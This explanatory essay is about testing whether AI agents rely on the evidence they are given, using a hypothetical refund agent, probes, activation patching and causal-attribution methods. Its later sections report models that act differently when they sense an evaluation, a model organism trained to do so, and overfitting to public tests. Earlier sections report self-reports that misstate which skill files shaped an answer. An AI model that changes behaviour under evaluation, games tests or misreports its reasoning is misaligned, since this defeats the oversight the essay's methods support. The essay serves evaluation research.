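A simple score is the share of correct evidence a system follows minus the share of wrong evidence it follows. A system that copies all the evidence scores zero, as does one that ignores it all. Based on ClashEval's figures, Claude Opus scores 59 points, GPT-4o 30 and Llama-3 26.

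This overstates how well Llama-3 did, because it often replaced its correct answer with a third one that was in neither the document nor its memory. A stricter version adds the shares of correct answers in the two rows and subtracts 100. On that version, Claude Opus scores 49, GPT-4o 23 and Llama-3 zero. Flagging a conflict and refusing a task should be counted separately. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* found that on realistic writing tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to do the work and correct the false claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused when the stakes were high.

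If the tester can read the system's probabilities, the *Brier score* handles close cases better. It is the squared difference between the probability the system gives a claim and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. In the case with even odds, half of the parcels with a "delivered" record had been delivered. An agent that copies the record and is certain of delivery averages 0.50, one that stays at its 10% prior averages 0.41, and one that moves to 50% averages 0.25.

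Choosing between two systems also requires knowing how often the evidence is right when it conflicts with the prior. Call that share $\pi$, and let $f_R$ and $f_W$ be the shares of right and wrong evidence that the system follows. With $c_N$ as the cost of neglect and $c_O$ as the cost of over-deference, the expected loss per conflict is

$$L = \pi\, c_N (1 - f_R) + (1 - \pi)\, c_O f_W.$$

Suppose one refund agent follows 98% of correct records and 60% of wrong ones, while a more skeptical agent follows 85% and 20%. The skeptical agent has the better simple score, which subtracts the second rate from the first (65 points against 38). But if 95% of conflicting records are correct and both kinds of error are equally bad, the skeptical agent makes a mistake in about 15% of conflicts and the trusting agent in about 5%. The skeptical agent makes fewer mistakes only when fewer than about 75% of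 conflicting records are correct.

*Don't Pick a Winner* shows how much results can depend on the mix of altered and unaltered documents. On ClashEval records, 89% of which had an altered document, a method that ignored the document and often declined to answer beat the paper's own system by about 20 points. On the unaltered documents, the same method did 54 points worse than the paper's system. A shop can estimate its own mix from old claims in which the record contradicted the agent's blind answer and the shop later learned what had happened to the parcel.

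## What self-reports, reasoning traces and internal measurements add

Testing an agent by changing its evidence takes many runs. The worked example took 3,000 runs for 200 refund claims. An overseer could instead ask the agent whether it used the delivery record, read its written reasoning, or examine the numbers inside the model. These methods need fewer runs, but they can replace a test only if they identify the decisions that a different record would have changed.

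### Asking the model what it used

In *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared models' reports of which skill files they used with the results of reruns. Skill files are reusable written instructions that an agent can load for a type of task. Twelve models answered 300 true-or-false logic problems without a skill file and with each of six versions of one. Some versions reworded or renamed the procedure, and others corrupted it or replaced it with a different one. In this protocol, BACKTRACE, the model commits to an answer before anyone asks which skills it used, so the question can't affect the answer.

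A model's reports about whether it used a skill file can be wrong in two ways. In *silent uptake*, the file changes the answer but the model doesn't report using it. In *performative use*, the model reports using the file but would give the same answer without it.

Hu and colleagues then checked whether four signals from a single run could predict which answers would change without the skill file. The answer changed in 34% of 3,600 runs. Precision is the share of flagged runs in which the answer changed, and recall is the share of changed answers that the signal flagged.

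| Signal | Runs flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model says it used the skill | 95% | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| The reasoning mentions the skill | 7% | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| The reasoning resembles the skill's text | 49% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Another language model judges that the skill mattered | 76% | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Flagging runs at random would give a precision of 0.34, so these signals were practically useless for finding the answers that depended on the skill.

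The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the signals, though. In ten of the twelve models, an irrelevant skill file changed about as many answers as the correct one, or more. Many of the changes were probably reactions to extra text, or random variation, since each condition ran only once. No honest report about the skill's content could predict such changes. The exceptions were GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, where the correct file changed 56% of answers and the irrelevant one 10%. Their self-reports were no more helpful, because both models said they had used the correct skill on nearly every problem.

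On a set of easier problems, eight models answered everything correctly with or without the skill file, yet always said they had used it. "Performative" may be too harsh a word for these reports, since someone who could cook a dish from memory can still truthfully say they used a recipe. But an overseer can't learn from such a report whether the answer depended on the file.

#### From instructions to observations

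A skill file contains instructions, and removing them often changes nothing because a model may already be able to reason through a logic problem without them. A delivery record contains observations, such as where a particular parcel is, that the model can't work out on its own. Reports about delivery records could therefore be more accurate than reports about skills, because more of the decisions would depend on the records.

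There is some evidence that the problem carries over. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, a model was usually wrong about which document had mattered most. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) placed a preference either in the user's message or in a tool's reply. All 15 open models were more likely to adopt the preference without acknowledging it when it came from the tool. The cues were preferences rather than facts, though, and the researchers wrote the tool calls that the models continued from.

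Specific details are more informative than a general statement that the agent used the evidence. If the refund agent writes that the last scan was at the Leeds depot, and only the record contains that detail, then the record's content reached the agent's output. However, the agent could still have approved the refund claim without the record.

It may also help to ask a model whether a given edit to its prompt would change its behavior. Researchers at Anthropic trained two models to make this prediction, using thousands of edits whose effects they had measured. *Would this change your answer?* reports that both models became much better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer, although the training included no hints. Collecting the training data took many reruns, so this method reduces the need for reruns only after training.

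### Editing the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A tester can edit that text and check whether the answer changes. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, reversed the first step of a GPT-4o agent's reasoning and let it write the remaining steps again. The answer stayed essentially the same in 96% of cases on science, 92% on general knowledge and 20% on mathematics. (The paper mentions both 500 queries and 30 audited traces. The three percentages can't all come from 30 traces, since 96% requires at least 23 and 92% at least 12 more, so they are only a rough guide.)

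Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning on factual questions has little effect on the answers. But after its reasoning was edited, the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and corrected it. In one case, the edit made the agent start from a denial of human-caused climate change, and it still reached its original answer. Recovering from a planted mistake is desirable, and it doesn't show that the original reasoning had no influence.

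Trace edits can be even more misleading about external evidence. Suppose the record reads "lost" and the refund agent notes this in its reasoning. The tester changes the note to "delivered" but leaves the record unchanged. An agent that checks the note against the record will still approve the claim, and its reasoning will count as unfaithful on a trace test even though its decision follows the evidence. An agent that decides from its notes alone will reject the claim and pass the test, even if it wrote the note by guessing. Editing the note tests whether the decision depends on the note, but the tester has to change the record to test whether the note depends on the record.

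*Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, keeps a tool-using agent's evidence fixed, edits its reasoning, and measures whether the evidence still supports its final answer. This helps determine whether written reasoning helps agents give supported answers, but it can't show whether the answers depend on the evidence, because the evidence never changes.

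A small edit may also leave the same information elsewhere in the reasoning. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents decided whether to move a file that might be locked. Reversing the statements about the lock in an agent's reasoning changed the decision in only one of the tested pairs. For Qwen3-8B, the edit raised the log-probability of moving a locked file by 4.2, but not enough to change the command. The rest of the reasoning still contained the agent's original conclusions and plan.

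Replacing the reasoning entirely has much larger effects. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid, using a text map that showed its current position. They paired the map from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, then forced an immediate choice. The model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the substituted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally chosen from that map. Unlike Khanzadeh's agent, it had no chance to detect the conflict and recover.

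The reasoning can strongly influence an action, but reading it is a poor way to tell when the model decided. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at many points and forced it to choose. In all but one of 753 decisions, its preferred move had stopped changing before a choice appeared in the text, typically 523 tokens earlier.

### Reading information from the activations

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token the model processes. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a particular fact from them. For the refund agent, a tester would run several hundred claims, save the activations from one layer, and train the probe to tell "lost" records from "delivered" ones. If the probe works on new claims, the activations contain the parcel's status.

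Internal measurements can help explain why an answer didn't change in a test. Either the new evidence never reached the model's later layers, or it did and the model's prior outweighed it. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested this by showing ten image models pictures of objects in the wrong color, such as a blue banana. The models' final scores favored the pictured color in 58% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Probes could read the pictured color from early layers about equally well whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow". In most of the failures, then, the model had encoded the pictured color but didn't use it in its answer.

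Information that a probe can detect may not influence the output. A probe for the parcel's status might succeed because the complaint mentions frozen tracking, or because the model represents many details that it never uses.

#### The belief-action gap

Okcu and colleagues tried to measure how far an agent's actions fall short of the information inside it. Before the model began reasoning, their probes could tell whether it had the key and whether the door was open with 100% accuracy, and could place the agent within one cell of its true position 95.5% of the time. They then estimated how much the agent valued each state, based on its own past moves. The *belief-action gap* is

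$$\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[V(a')] - \mathbb{E}[V(a)],$$

where $a$ is the move the agent made, $V(a)$ is the estimated value of the state it leads to, and the average runs over the states that the probes consider possible. A gap of zero means that the agent made the best move given what the probes could read.

Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the probes read the agent's position less accurately afterwards. These figures depend on the estimated values, which predicted only 29% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Part of the gap may therefore come from wrong estimates of what the agent was trying to do.

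A few individual cases are more convincing. In three, the agent walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Its preferred move also changed from good to bad during the reasoning on 161 occasions, and in 66 of these its answers to six questions about the current state remained correct. Knowing the state isn't always enough to choose a good move, because the agent must also plan a route, but avoiding a wall takes no planning.

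#### Probes for mirages

*Mirage Probes* looked for internal signs that a model is answering without using the image. The researchers paraphrased each question four ways and ran every version with and without the image. They labelled an answer mirage-like if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, and not mirage-like if the model said in the run without the image that it couldn't answer. They trained the probe on pairs of paraphrases with opposite labels, which made it harder for the probe to succeed by recognizing the topic.

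Simple probes using activations from the run with the image reached 72% accuracy for one model and 61% for another across three benchmarks. A classifier that used only the words of the responses reached 65% and 52%. The probes therefore picked up some information that this classifier missed, but their advantage was modest.

Probes trained on the difference between the activations with and without the image did much better, at 92% and 77%. But they don't spare the tester the extra run without the image, because they need one for every question, and a tester who has both runs can work out the label by comparing the answers.

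The paper suggests that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from clues in the text and one in which it internally constructs a false image. The evidence for this is indirect. The probes worked best on a set of radiology questions whose text contained few clues to the answer. The researchers present the distinction as a hypothesis and didn't test it by changing the activations.

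#### Predicting the effect of an edit

If reading a model's activations could replace changing the evidence, it should help predict what a change would do. *Would this change your answer?* tested this by having an AI agent read a transcript and estimate whether a proposed edit to the prompt would change a certain behavior. Some versions of the agent could also make five queries to a tool that described the model's activations. None of the three tools tested improved the predictions. Their descriptions usually covered both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never whether one caused the other.

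### Copying activations between runs

*Activation patching* changes the activations instead of just reading them. The idea of treating parts of a language model as mediators goes back to Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They prompted GPT-2 with text such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio of "he" to "she" from 0.14 to 13.1. They then kept "nurse" but set individual parts of the network to the values they had taken with "man". A few parts accounted for much of the effect.

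Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure, which for the refund agent would go as follows:

1. Run the agent with the original record and save its activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run it with the replacement record. This is the corrupted run.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite one component's activations with those saved from the clean run. This is the patched run.
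4. Compare the model's raw scores for "approve" and "reject" in all three runs.

If $d$ is the score for "approve" minus the score for "reject", the share of the effect that the component restores is

$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If $d$ is 4 with the "lost" record, −2 with the "delivered" record and 1 after patching, the component restores 3 of the 6 points, or half. The 3-point change is the natural indirect effect of the record through that component, so the shares for different components needn't add up to 100%.

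The meaning of a patching result depends on how the two runs differ. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses the same picture in both runs, such as one of a blue strawberry, and changes the prompt so that the model answers either from the picture or from its prior. Patching between those runs finds the components that determine which source the model uses. A tester would have to change the picture to find the components that represent the color.

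#### Unnatural states

A patched model contains activations from two different inputs, a combination it may never produce by itself. Some researchers also corrupt the input with random noise, which makes the activations even less typical. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, adds enough noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with replacing a key phrase by a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" by "The Colosseum". In a test of factual recall, the largest effect was two to five times as large with noise, and the two methods sometimes identified different components as important. They recommend replacements because these keep the input normal. A realistic delivery record is preferable to a blank one for the same reason.

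#### Missing or duplicated routes

Patching activations in the wrong place can make evidence seem to have no effect. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied activations from a run with a normal picture into a run with a miscolored one. Patching only the last token, a common choice for text models, changed the answer from the color in the picture to the object's usual color in 0% to 1% of cases, while patching every token at the same layer changed it in 60% to 84%.

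The higher figure is less informative than it looks, because replacing every token's activations at a layer with those from the normal picture has the same effect on the next word as giving the model that picture. Patching only some of the tokens is more informative. Patching the image tokens alone changed 51% to 84% of answers, while patching the text tokens alone changed at most 2%, so at that layer the information about color was still mainly in the image tokens.

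Models can also compensate for a missing component. For Qwen2-VL, patching the image tokens changed 57% of answers and patching the text tokens changed none, but patching both changed 82%. So in about a quarter of cases, either group of tokens could preserve the original answer when the other was overwritten. Deleting a component, known as *ablation*, has the same weakness because another part of the model may compensate. A small effect from one patch or deletion is therefore poor evidence that the component normally does nothing. To reduce this risk, *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also patches three neighboring layers at a time.

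Okcu and colleagues ran into similar limits. From activations over the last dozen tokens of reasoning, they could predict fairly well how decided the model was. But pushing those activations towards a chosen move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, no better than a random push. Replacing all of them with activations from another decision succeeded in 20.8%. The model still had access to its earlier reasoning, which they had not changed. Also, being able to predict how decided a model is doesn't imply being able to control which move it prefers. The researchers say that the model may still be using the information.

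### When each signal is worth having

A weak signal can help an overseer choose which cases to rerun if the problem is more common among flagged cases than overall. Suppose 100 of 1,000 approvals didn't depend on the record, and a probe flags 70 of those along with 270 of the other 900. About 21% of the flagged approvals didn't depend on the record, compared with 10% overall, so rerunning flagged cases finds about twice as many of these approvals per run as rerunning cases at random. The overseer should also rerun a random sample of unflagged cases, because the probe missed 30. If a self-report flags 95% of runs and the problem is no more common among them than overall, it doesn't help the overseer choose. A self-report that the record was missing or contradictory is still worth following up, because an engineer can check the claim against the log.

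Internal measurements are most useful for locating the source of a fault that a behavioral test has already detected. If the agent approves a claim despite a "delivered" record, a probe can suggest whether the model lost the status early or retained it but let other information outweigh it. If the agent never looks up the record, patching can show where in the model that choice is made. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) traced the decision to call a tool in Qwen3-8B to the activations of the final prompt token at layer 24. Adding a single activation pattern there, derived from coding prompts, made the model call a tool on 70% of the customer-service turns where it would otherwise have replied in text. Removing the pattern prevented 37% of its calls. These findings cover only the decision to call a tool, not what the model does with the result.

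Patching can also confirm that a behavioral result has the expected cause. Suppose changing "lost" to "delivered" turns approvals into rejections. If restoring the activations for the status field brings the approvals back, the status probably caused the change. If restoring those for the date and signature fields brings back more approvals, the agent may have been reacting to something else in the edited record. When an agent takes several steps, the tester must also let it redo everything after the patch. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* did this by replaying whole games with one internal component removed.

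Probes and patching require access to the model's activations, which in practice means an open model or the developer's cooperation. A shop that uses a model through an API can still collect self-reports and any reasoning the provider shows, and it can test whether the output changes when it changes the delivery record.

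## How a test can mislead even when it is run correctly

A tester can use a realistic replacement record, run a sham edit and repeat every claim many times, and still draw a false conclusion. This can happen in five main ways.

| Failure | False conclusion | Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several items state the same fact | The agent doesn't use the fact | Deleting one item changes nothing, but a blind run changes the answer | Change every copy together |
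| The agent notices the test | It treats real customers' records the same way | Unedited replays differ from the live decisions, or comments about testing cluster in the edited runs | Use genuine or plausible records and compare with deployment |
| The result doesn't carry over | It holds for every claim, prompt and version | The effect varies widely between groups of test claims | Test rare claims separately and rerun after every change |
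| The agent has trained on the test | It follows evidence in general | It does far better on familiar edits than on new kinds | Keep some kinds of edit out of training |
| The agent uses the wrong feature | It uses the relevant content | A sham edit or a change of source moves the output | Edit one feature at a time |

### Two documents that state the same fact

Suppose the refund agent receives the delivery record and an email from the courier, and both state that the parcel was lost. The probability of approval is 0.2 with neither document and 0.9 with one or both. Deleting either document alone changes nothing, so a tester who deletes one at a time would conclude that the agent uses neither. Yet deleting both lowers the probability by 0.7.

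Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often long documents repeat a fact. For 19.5% of the questions they checked in one benchmark, the document also stated the relevant fact somewhere other than the location listed in the answer key. One survey figure, 92%, appeared in a chart and a sentence on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

The researchers then hid facts from four models. They looked at questions that a model had answered correctly and whose supporting fact had a copy elsewhere. For 41% to 56% of these questions, the answer stayed correct when they hid only the listed location but became wrong when they hid every known copy. Each percentage comes from only 25 to 32 questions, and the researchers ensured that a copy was always present. The figures therefore show how badly single deletions can mislead when copies exist, but they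 don't measure how often single deletions mislead overall.

Finding the copies first takes less work than testing every combination of documents, since even ten documents have 45 pairs and 1,024 subsets. Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact, search for passages that might repeat it, and check each one. Hiding the passages the model accepted closed 78% of the gap between the results of hiding only the listed location and hiding every known copy. This method still missed about half of the pages with copies.

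As with a single document, a strong prior can hide the effect of deletion, so the tester should also change both documents to "delivered". Changing only one would test how the agent handles a contradiction.

#### Sharing the credit

The *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides the total effect among the documents. It averages what each document adds over every order in which the tester could add them. If the record comes first, it adds 0.7 and the email adds nothing. If the email comes first, the contributions are reversed. Each document therefore gets 0.35. In general, document $i$ gets

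$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ documents and $v(S)$ is the probability of approval with only the documents in $S$.

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) explains that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four standard axioms, including that the values must add up to the total effect and that a document that never contributes must get zero. But an exact calculation for ten documents requires testing all 1,024 subsets, which takes 5,120 runs per claim if each subset is run five times. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that exact values are practical only for small numbers of documents, and that treating the documents as independent is unrealistic because documents retrieved for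 one query tend to overlap.

The Shapley value also does not show how the documents combine. Suppose the record gives only a parcel code and the email lists the codes of lost parcels, so the probability is 0.9 with both documents and 0.2 otherwise. Each document again gets a Shapley value of 0.35, although deleting either one now lowers the probability by 0.7. If ten documents repeated the same fact, each would get 0.07, and an overseer might dismiss all of them as unimportant. The tester should report the single and joint deletions alongside the Shapley values.

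ContextCite's scores also split the credit between copies of a passage. In Yuan and colleagues' test, a passage with a copy elsewhere scored about a third as high as one without a copy.

#### Overdetermination and pre-emption

Philosophers call an effect *overdetermined* when it has two causes and either alone would have been enough to produce it. This is a problem for the "but-for" test used in law, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. If lightning and an arsonist's match both set fire to a forest, and either alone would have burned it down, neither passes the test.

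In *pre-emption*, one cause acts first and stops the other from taking effect. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, although it clearly caused the bottle to break.

Halpern and Pearl's original definition, in *Causes and Explanations*, lets the investigator change other circumstances, within limits, before applying the but-for test. If the email is removed first, deleting the record changes the agent's decision, so the record is a cause, and by the same argument so is the email. Halpern's modified definition lets the investigator hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. Since the email was present, deleting the record alone still has no effect. The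 decision changes only if both are deleted, so the pair is the cause and each document is part of it.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* extends the original definition by giving each cause a *degree of responsibility* of $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Each of the two documents has a responsibility of 1/2, because the tester must first delete the other one. In an election won 11–0, each voter has a responsibility of 1/6.

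Pre-emption arises when an agent chooses what to read. Suppose the agent looks up the delivery record first and searches the inbox only if the record is missing. In the ordinary run, it never opens the email. The approval probabilities are the same as before, but the accounts now lead to different conclusions.

| Account | Agent receives both documents | Agent never opens the email |
|---|---|---|
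| But-for test | Neither is a cause | Neither is a cause |
| Original Halpern–Pearl definition | Each is a cause | Only the record is a cause |
| Modified definition | The pair is the cause | Only the record is a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | Zero for the email |
| Shapley value | 0.35 each | 0.35 each |

The Shapley value gives half the credit to an email that the agent never saw. The modified definition suggests a better test: delete the record and keep the inbox closed, as it was in the original run. The probability then falls to 0.2. This test works because the log shows what the agent opened. If a model receives both documents in one prompt, deleting them can't reveal which one it used, as Yuan and colleagues point out.

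Philosophers still disagree about these definitions. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) argues that the two main theories in the Halpern–Pearl tradition violate a basic constraint on how to treat such cases. A tester can report what each deletion did without settling the dispute.

### A system that notices the test

Recent models often recognize that they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation based on 54,218 of its own past coding tasks. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced that traffic, so it isn't an exact baseline for either model. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of an Anthropic system card, reports awareness in about 29% of audit scenarios, based on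 measurements inside the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam mentioned being tested about as often in safety tests as in deployment, except in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it expects no real consequences. A refund agent that suspects a test might read the record more carefully than usual, so the test would overstate how much its outputs normally depend on the record. It might instead dismiss the record as fake, and the test would then understate that dependence.

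An agent that behaves differently during tests can still bias the result when the tester compares branches. Suppose the agent reads every record during tests but only half of them in live use. The original, sham and replacement branches would all look normal, but the measured effect would be about twice the effect in live use. To detect this, the tester can compare the agent's decisions in the original branch with its live decisions on the same claims. If the agent mentions testing in 1% of original and sham runs but 12% of replacement runs, something about the replacement probably looks artificial to it.

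An agent that doesn't mention being tested may still be aware of it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints (labels for kinds of data) to Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. The model sometimes added them without mentioning an evaluation in its reasoning. Discarding every run that mentions a test is therefore only a partial check. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol across all tasks, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the difference, but awareness that the models didn't state still could.

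A tester can make a test less noticeable by using natural variation in the evidence. Couriers sometimes mark a parcel as lost and correct the record when they find it. The tester can replay the claim with each version of the record, both of which are genuine. The two versions will usually differ in more than the parcel's status, so this method is less precise than a minimal edit.

When an edit is necessary, the tester can show a separate model the real record and the edited one and ask which is real. If the model is right about half the time, it can't tell them apart. OpenAI used a similar check on whole runs, and the judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time.

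Building the test from deployment records also helps. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs of test awareness roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in production, but at most 2.6 times as often in simulated deployments as in production. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes related methods, such as using a product's real instructions and tool definitions, or adding a test request to the end of a real usage record.

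### Results that don't carry over

A sample of 200 claims can give a precise average and still miss the cases that matter most. If one claim in 1,000 involves a parcel seized by customs, there is an 82% chance that the sample contains none. The tester has to find or construct such claims and report their results separately.

The average effect also depends on the mix of claims. In the earlier substitution example, changing the status from "lost" to "delivered" lowered approvals by an average of 55 points. That average could combine a 60-point drop on 180 domestic claims with a 10-point drop on 20 international ones. If the shop expanded abroad and half of its claims became international, the average effect would shrink to 35 points even though the agent had not changed.

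A new prompt can also change an agent's behavior, and by different amounts for different models. OpenAI tested models in simulated workplaces and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorized purchases. Adding a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 18.8% to 8.0%, but GPT-6 Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. These tests didn't measure whether outputs depended on the information given, but they show why a result for one prompt or model is weak evidence about another. A new agent framework can matter just as much, for example if it summarizes tool results and drops the detail that the tester edited.

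Newer versions aren't always better at handling missing evidence, as GPT-5.2's results with missing images showed. An organization should therefore keep a fixed set of claims and rerun it whenever the model, prompt or framework changes. It should decide beforehand how much the effect must change to require a full new test.

### Training to the test

Once a test is public, a developer can train a system to pass it, either deliberately or by including similar examples in the training data. Suppose the published test always changes the status field from "lost" to "delivered", and the refund agent trains on thousands of such pairs. It might learn to read delivery records properly or only to follow the status field. The hypothetical results below, which give the share of correct responses, suggest the latter.

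| Edit | Correct response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status changes to "delivered" (used in training) | Reject | 62% | 97% |
| Status is blank, but the driver's note says "handed to customer" | Reject | 51% | 53% |
| Status is "delivered", but the scan shows the wrong street | Approve | 48% | 29% |
| Only the depot changes | Keep the decision | 96% | 82% |

After training, the agent did much better on the published edit but barely better on the driver's note. It got worse at spotting a delivery to the wrong address because it relied too heavily on the status field. It also changed its decision more often when the depot changed, perhaps because it had learned to change its answer whenever a record was edited. Testing both before and after training matters because a low score on the held-out edits may only mean that those edits are harder.

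Replacing old test items with new ones of the same kind can expose memorized answers, but it can miss other shortcuts. After GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of software vulnerabilities, OpenAI built a new version from 20 vulnerabilities disclosed more recently because of concerns about contamination. But testing an agent on new delivery records with the same status edit wouldn't reveal that it had learned to follow the status field.

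To expose that, the tester needs kinds of edit that the agent hasn't trained on. Similarly, half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed tests of *jailbreaks* (prompts that try to get a model to give harmful help) came from an attacker model that the company had not used to generate training data. For a dependence test, the tester could keep some kinds of edit, and the software that makes them, out of training, in case the agent learns to recognize that software's style. Held-out edits become less useful if developers repeatedly use the results to choose between versions of the agent, so the tester should keep some unused until the final test.

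A better score can be a reason for concern. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, wrote in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that seeing far fewer undesirable tendencies in future models could make METR more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

### The right evidence, the wrong feature

If a diagnosis changes when a tester removes or replaces an X-ray, the diagnosis depends on the X-ray. But the system may be responding to something other than the patient's lungs.

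In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, following the methods of earlier studies that had reported high accuracy. The images of infected patients came from publications and other online sources, while those of uninfected patients came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the disease. The networks did well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals.

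Maps of influential image regions often highlighted the *laterality markers*, the labels that show the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between an image of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the first image, which divided the odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the second, which multiplied them by about a million.

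As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the first image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and only four raised the second image's score more. The published figures cover only one pair of images, but another edit had a similar effect. Moving the shoulders in an uninfected patient's image to the top corners raised the log-odds by 6.57, probably because the images of infected patients tended to show the shoulders there.

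The refund agent could have a similar fault. If one courier loses far more parcels than the others, the agent may have learned to approve claims when that courier's name appears in the record. Replacing the whole record would then change many decisions and seem to show that the agent uses the status. The tester can separate the two features by changing each while keeping the other fixed. A sham edit, such as changing the depot, can also reveal this kind of fault by accident. If that edit changes many approvals, the agent may be using the depot as evidence.

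Testing at a new hospital can reveal that a system relies on the wrong feature, but a good result there doesn't rule this out. DeGrave and colleagues found the same difference in patients' positioning in their second dataset, so a network could use it there too.

There may also be too many misleading features to edit one by one. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. They measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. The AUC was 0.931 on new images from those systems and 0.815 on images from a third. Pneumonia rates at the first two systems differed so much (34.2% and 1.2%) that ranking their patients by system rate alone, ignoring the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

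Another network correctly identified the hospital system for 99.95% of the X-rays from one of the two systems. A metal marker was a strong clue, but on average about 36 of an image's 49 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence. Editing only the marker might therefore leave the network's answer unchanged, just as deleting one of two matching documents does, because the remaining evidence is enough. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* found that cropping images to the lungs still left clues to their source that networks could use.

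A tester who edits the relevant feature doesn't have to find every clue. For example, a radiologist could help add realistic signs of pneumonia to healthy patients' X-rays from each hospital, leaving the rest of each image unchanged. A system that reads the lungs should score each edited X-ray higher than the original, whichever hospital it came from.
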